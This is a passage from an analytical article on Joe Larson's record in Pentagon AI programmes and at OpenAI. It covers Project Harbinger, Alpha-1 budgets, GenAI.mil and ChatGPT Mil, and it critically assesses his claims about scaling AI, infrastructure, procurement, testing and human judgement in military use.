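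Larson left less than six months after the memo, so most of the findings came later. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) found many possible uses but warned that models still made things up and that methods for testing them were limited. Even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power. The summary recommended closing the task force and dividing its work among permanent offices.

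Plumb did so on 11 December 2024. DefenseScoop reported that she told reporters the group had analysed hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas covering warfighting and management. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, took over to carry out pilots in those areas. AFCEA, a defence communications association, reported that the cell would start with $100 million.

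### Project Harbinger

The "acoustic energies" that the statement credited Harbinger with detecting are underwater sounds. The U.S. Navy's *NWDC Guest Speaker Series* (2020) reports that Captain John McGunnigle, a submariner, began leading the project in August 2018, when it was part of Project Maven.

Larson was Maven's deputy chief at the time, so he may have been involved in Harbinger long before he joined the CDAO. Lugo later listed it among the programmes that had started at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Harbinger may have moved between Maven and the Center, or Lugo may have been speaking loosely. Either way, it was several years old when the CDAO took it on, so only part of its development can have happened in the office's first year.

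Software of this kind usually turns a recording from an underwater microphone into a picture of which frequencies are loud at each moment. A ship's engine or propeller tends to leave a regular pattern in the picture, and a model can learn to distinguish it from the sounds of waves, whales and other ships. The Navy has not published Harbinger's method.

The most detailed public description comes from a contract notice that the department posted in May 2025, which HigherGov's *Project Harbinger* (2025) summarises. Harbinger works in a secret cloud environment and supports submarines, maritime patrol aircraft and the Navy's undersea surveillance system. Its users upload and label data, train and test models, and send the models to the units that need them. They can also work in a second environment set up under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States.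 In the notice, the department justified using Amazon's cloud service without a competition on the grounds that no other company could meet the project's needs.

The public accounts do not give the range at which the algorithms detect a submarine, how often they raise false alarms, or which improvements came during Larson's time. The Navy has good reason to keep most of that secret, but without these details this part of the statement is impossible to check.

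### The scaffolding in 2025 and 2026

Alpha-1 remained in the budget after Larson's tenure and the directorate had ended. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* shows a dedicated budget line of about $53 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, and a request for $582.6 million in 2026. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025) described the money as paying for labelling and tools to deploy models across the department.

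The original idea grew less than the nearly elevenfold increase suggests, because the department had moved other work into the budget line. The request covered pilots with generative AI companies and cloud environments for working with allies, including the AUKUS environment that Harbinger uses.

Replicator, Hicks's plan to field thousands of cheap drones, was one of Alpha-1's main intended customers, and it had changed as well. In 2024 the CDAO was to create a data and AI hub for Replicator, and Alpha-1 was to provide parts of the hub. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since essentially absorbed Replicator.

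When Stanley testified about the office's priorities in May 2026, he did not mention Alpha-1 or scaffolding, but some of the same work appears under newer names. Ender's Foundry is a simulation environment for developing tactics and improving how people and machines work together. Sky Blue, a cloud environment included in the Alpha-1 request, supports assistance to Ukraine. GenAI.mil gives staff direct access to commercial models and had over 1.2 million users. Stanley did not discuss data labelling, so it is unclear whether Lugo's first service still runs in its old form.

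The largest sums are now for computing power, which Task Force Lima had found in short supply. Stanley described an "AI Arsenal" of national data centres for training the biggest models, regional ones for adapting models to local data, and portable ones for units in the field. According to DefenseScoop, the department asked for nearly $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, about fifty times the previous year's request for Alpha-1.

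## What Larson has said about scaling AI in government

Almost all of Larson's published remarks on AI date from his time at OpenAI. Most are about scaling, which means taking a tool that works for one group and making it work reliably for many, with costs and support the organisation can sustain.

A pilot is a trial with few users, and it can succeed for reasons that don't apply at a larger scale. Project Maven's algorithms became useful in Somalia after the team sent someone to work beside the analysts, which it could not have done at every base. The number of errors also grows with use. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of its answers wrong. A pilot with 1,000 answers a day will produce 10 errors a day, few enough for the developers to study each one. If a million people ask one question each, 10,000 of them will get a wrong answer, and most won't have a developer nearby.

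A large number of users doesn't prove that a tool has scaled either. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal launched in December 2025 and passed one million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* that it had 1.7 million by the end of August 2026, out of a workforce of about 3 million. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered everyone to log in, and a count of unique users includes people who tried the portal only once.

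### From the Pentagon to OpenAI

While in office, Larson held a fireside chat with Brian Raymond, the head of the company Unstructured, at a 2023 industry conference. The AI Conference's *Joe Larson* (2023) lists the title, "The Pentagon's AI/ML Evolution", along with a video and a biography.

After leaving the department, he returned to Anduril as senior vice president and chief of staff. (Wash100 (2026), an awards programme for government contracting, lists him as senior vice president of national security operations.) While in that job, he appeared on Second Front's podcast episode *Ep 48. Frontiers of Conflict* (2024), released on 9 April 2024. The publisher describes the episode as a conversation about algorithmic warfare, policy and the importance of "agility and innovation".

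No transcript of either conversation seems to be public, and a title or blurb is poor evidence of what a speaker thought. Credo AI's *U.S. Competitiveness* likewise offers only a description of a panel on trusted AI that he joined after moving to OpenAI.

Larson became OpenAI's vice president and head of government in July 2025, according to Wash100. On 12 September he spoke at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington, and DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025) quotes his remarks. He said ChatGPT had more than 800 million daily users, though he probably meant weekly users, the figure OpenAI normally published. "At an individual level, AI is there," he said. The harder question in his job was what adoption looks like "at an institutional level".

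Larson answered that an institution needs a partnership with its supplier as well as access to a model. The partnership would have to cover infrastructure, data and, most importantly, security. He discussed these subjects again the following year.

### The argument of the 2026 keynote

Larson gave his fullest remarks on scaling AI in government on 26 February 2026, in a keynote at the GovCon Executive Leadership Summit, an event for government contractors. The main public account is GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Executive* (2026). The company behind the summit owns GovCon Wire and also gave Larson an award at the event. The account is short and mixes quotation with paraphrase, so some gaps in the argument may come from the reporting.

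Larson argued that AI is improving faster than agencies are learning to use it, and that to catch up they should fix their infrastructure, spend more on safety and work more closely with the companies that build the models.

Larson thought the "gap between what AI can do and how people use it" was growing. Public servants still asked him mostly about tasks familiar since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, such as drafting emails and summarising reports. He considered these useful but well short of making AI part of an agency's mission. He based his view of the gap on his own meetings and gave no measure of AI's capability or use.

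OpenAI's later work for the Pentagon partly supports Larson's view. In August the department added ChatGPT Mil, a separate version of ChatGPT, to GenAI.mil. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested using it to simplify paperwork and draft transport requirements, which is close to the modest use Larson had described. Other parts of the military had already gone much further. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude to identify targets in the February strikes on Iran. The gap may be wide in office work but much narrower in targeting.

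Larson blamed much of the difficulty of scaling AI on infrastructure. When enthusiastic officials came to see him, he asked what computing they had, and it was often not enough for what they wanted. GovCon Wire adds that some may lack the "power," which could mean electricity or processing capacity. "The infrastructure and data have to be there for AI to work," Larson said. He was thinking particularly of AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps.

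Agents need more than chatbots do, as a hypothetical example shows. A chatbot that drafts an email may run its model once. An agent that reconciles supply records with maintenance records might run the model 50 times and open a database at many of those steps. An office that switched 1,000 daily requests from the chatbot to the agent would go from 1,000 model runs a day to 50,000. It would also need working connections to the databases and rules about what the agent may change.

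Larson's point about infrastructure is the best-supported part of the keynote. Task Force Lima had run short of computing power, and the teams in the combatant commands had trouble getting data. Toh and Ayoub, both critics of military AI, agree that large-scale adoption takes vast amounts of data and computing. But Larson gave no figures for how many agencies fall short, or by how much. The paraphrased claim that the infrastructure "isn't changing" is also too strong. Since 2022 the Pentagon has had a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and has already awarded $1 billion of work under it.

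Larson also warned against expecting a commercial model to perform as well, or as safely, in government work. "You can't just slap these into sensitive public sector domains," he said. ChatGPT Mil, for example, took months to deploy even for unclassified tasks. Work on it began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July, but it arrived on 31 August. A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing a model for GenAI.mil is "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

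The delay shows that security takes time, but it reveals little about performance. Toh and Ayoub provide evidence about performance that Larson did not. Image-recognition systems that are nearly perfect on clear footage can make more mistakes when the picture is grainy or badly lit, and language models can miss sarcasm or coded threats in the posts that analysts ask them to read.

His claim about budgets is the weakest. According to GovCon Wire, he said that the agencies that use AI best spend a large part of their budgets on trust and safety. He apparently named no agency and gave no percentage. Even if the pattern is real, agencies with more money and better engineers might simply be good at both AI and trust and safety.

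Larson argued that laboratories and government have to work together on reliability. "You can't solve these reliability challenges in the abstract," he said, adding that agencies need a way to report problems to the people building the models. The Marine Corps' experience with Smart Sensor, which needed retraining when it moved from land to sea, fits this view. However, the safeguards on ChatGPT Mil limit what information reaches OpenAI. The system keeps its users' data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on that data. Officials could still pass on error reports and test results, but Larson did not explain how this would work with sensitive material.

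The government also needs information from contractors, because closer collaboration would help it only if it could examine what it was getting. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which had asked contractors to fill in worksheets about how they met the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department lacked the staff and tools to check, and depended on the companies to monitor themselves.

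Finally, Larson said that federal buying policies largely reflect how the government bought military equipment before the Second World War. This is exaggerated. The law requiring contractors to certify their costs dates from 1962, and in 1989 Congress created "other transactions", agreements that avoid many of the usual rules. Spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. OpenAI's own Pentagon award, worth up to $200 million, was one of these agreements. Larson's point is stronger if it concerns what happens after a purchase, because a model needs continual testing and updating in a way that a truck does not.

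In the keynote, Larson also assumed that agencies should use AI for more of their work. Supporting that assumption would require evidence about results in particular jobs, and the published account of the keynote contains none.

### The objection from commercial interest

Larson's job is to sell AI to governments, and most of what he recommends would be good for OpenAI. Agencies with more computing power can run larger models, and closer ties with laboratories make suppliers harder to replace. To win users, OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) offered each agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, which gave the company a reason to want those agencies to move on to more demanding uses.

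Larson gained a second interest in the area in July 2026, when he joined the board of Arkenstone Defense as lead independent director. ExecutiveBiz's *Joseph Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense's Board as Lead Independent Director* says the company helps commercial firms sell to the US government by handling tasks such as payroll, personnel security and accreditation. In a statement carried by Intelligence Community News' *Arkenstone names Joseph Larson as lead independent board director*, Larson predicted that commercial companies would build the next generation of defence technology. But he said "too many still underestimate what it takes to become a trusted government supplier". He thus puts some of the blame for slow adoption on the sellers, but Arkenstone charges to solve the problem he describes.

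Toh and Ayoub see a wider pattern of technology executives presenting AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as uniquely able to provide it. In 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four executives, including one from OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels to help guide the Army's AI strategy. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with industry, but Toh and Ayoub think the executives' advice could still increase demand for their companies' products. People also move from government to industry. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army.

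The best reply to doubts about Larson's interest in making sales is that he told potential customers things that would slow down a sale. He said that many of them were not ready and that the application should not take up the whole budget. People with nothing to sell, including Plumb when she ran the CDAO, had also reached some of the same conclusions. Larson's interest is therefore a weak reason to doubt him about infrastructure. It matters more for his claims about budgets and procurement, which have little support besides his word.

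### The objection from weakened testing

Another criticism is that the military is adopting AI quickly while cutting the staff and rules meant to catch AI failures. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The office oversees 268 systems, some of which rely heavily on AI. In November 2025 the Pentagon also began overhauling its purchasing, giving officials a mandate to "accept more risk".

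The standard for autonomous weapons had already loosened under the previous administration. A 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that such systems would keep failures to a minimum, while the 2023 version requires only that testing "provide sufficient confidence". Toh and Ayoub also describe a Navy exercise off California in which drone boats running software from Anduril, Larson's former employer, were so hard to coordinate that the Navy ordered a safety stand-down. Anduril said it later fixed the problem. The failure is a good argument for testing because it happened in an exercise.

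Larson's defenders could answer that he asked for more spending on safety, and that the products he has promoted in public are mainly for office work. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. The office that lost half its staff deals with major weapons, so the cuts may have little direct effect on a tool for drafting documents.

This is a fair defence of Larson's own position, but it is incomplete, because checking whether an attacker can break into ChatGPT Mil doesn't show whether its answers are right, and a wrong answer about supplies can matter in a war. OpenAI's models may also end up being used closer to combat. Toh and Ayoub report that the team behind one successful entry in a Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into instructions for machines. Larson does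 not mention the staff cuts or the contest in his published remarks.

### Autonomy, human judgement and catastrophic risk

Larson's remarks on autonomy concern software agents. At the Billington summit he asked what happens to security when AI changes from something people consult into a system that operates on their network and "has its own controls and authorities". An agent with permission to alter records can do damage that a chatbot cannot. He did not propose limits. In his published remarks, he does not say whether a weapon should be able to select and attack a target without a person's approval, although he once ran Project Maven.

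Larson spoke most clearly about human judgement in his statement on the launch of ChatGPT Mil. He said it would save time on unclassified work and that OpenAI's principles paired powerful tools with "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions". Nextgov printed the sentence on safeguards, while Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted only the part about efficiency. Larson did not define "meaningful" or give an example of a decision that a person must make.

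The definition matters because similar phrases can permit different things. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, people can meet this requirement by deciding how, when and where to use a weapon, without approving each shot. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, also used the word "appropriate" in Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses 'appropriate human judgment' in AI* (2026), when she said that a generation of analysts and service members would need training to keep applying such judgement. Larson's use of "meaningful" might signal a stricter standard, but one word in a product announcement isn't enough evidence to tell.

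OpenAI has published more detailed commitments as a company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Pentagon contract allowed use "for all lawful purposes" and cited existing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also planned software to block requests that crossed its own red lines. Larson does not explain or defend those terms in the public remarks discussed here.

Larson's published remarks also don't address catastrophic risk, such as an AI model helping someone make a weapon that could kill thousands of people. In its coverage of Billington, DefenseScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly added safeguards because their models seemed to be nearing high-risk levels for helping to produce certain weapons, but it quoted nothing from Larson on the subject. He may have discussed it in the 2023 or 2024 recordings, or at events that nobody wrote up.
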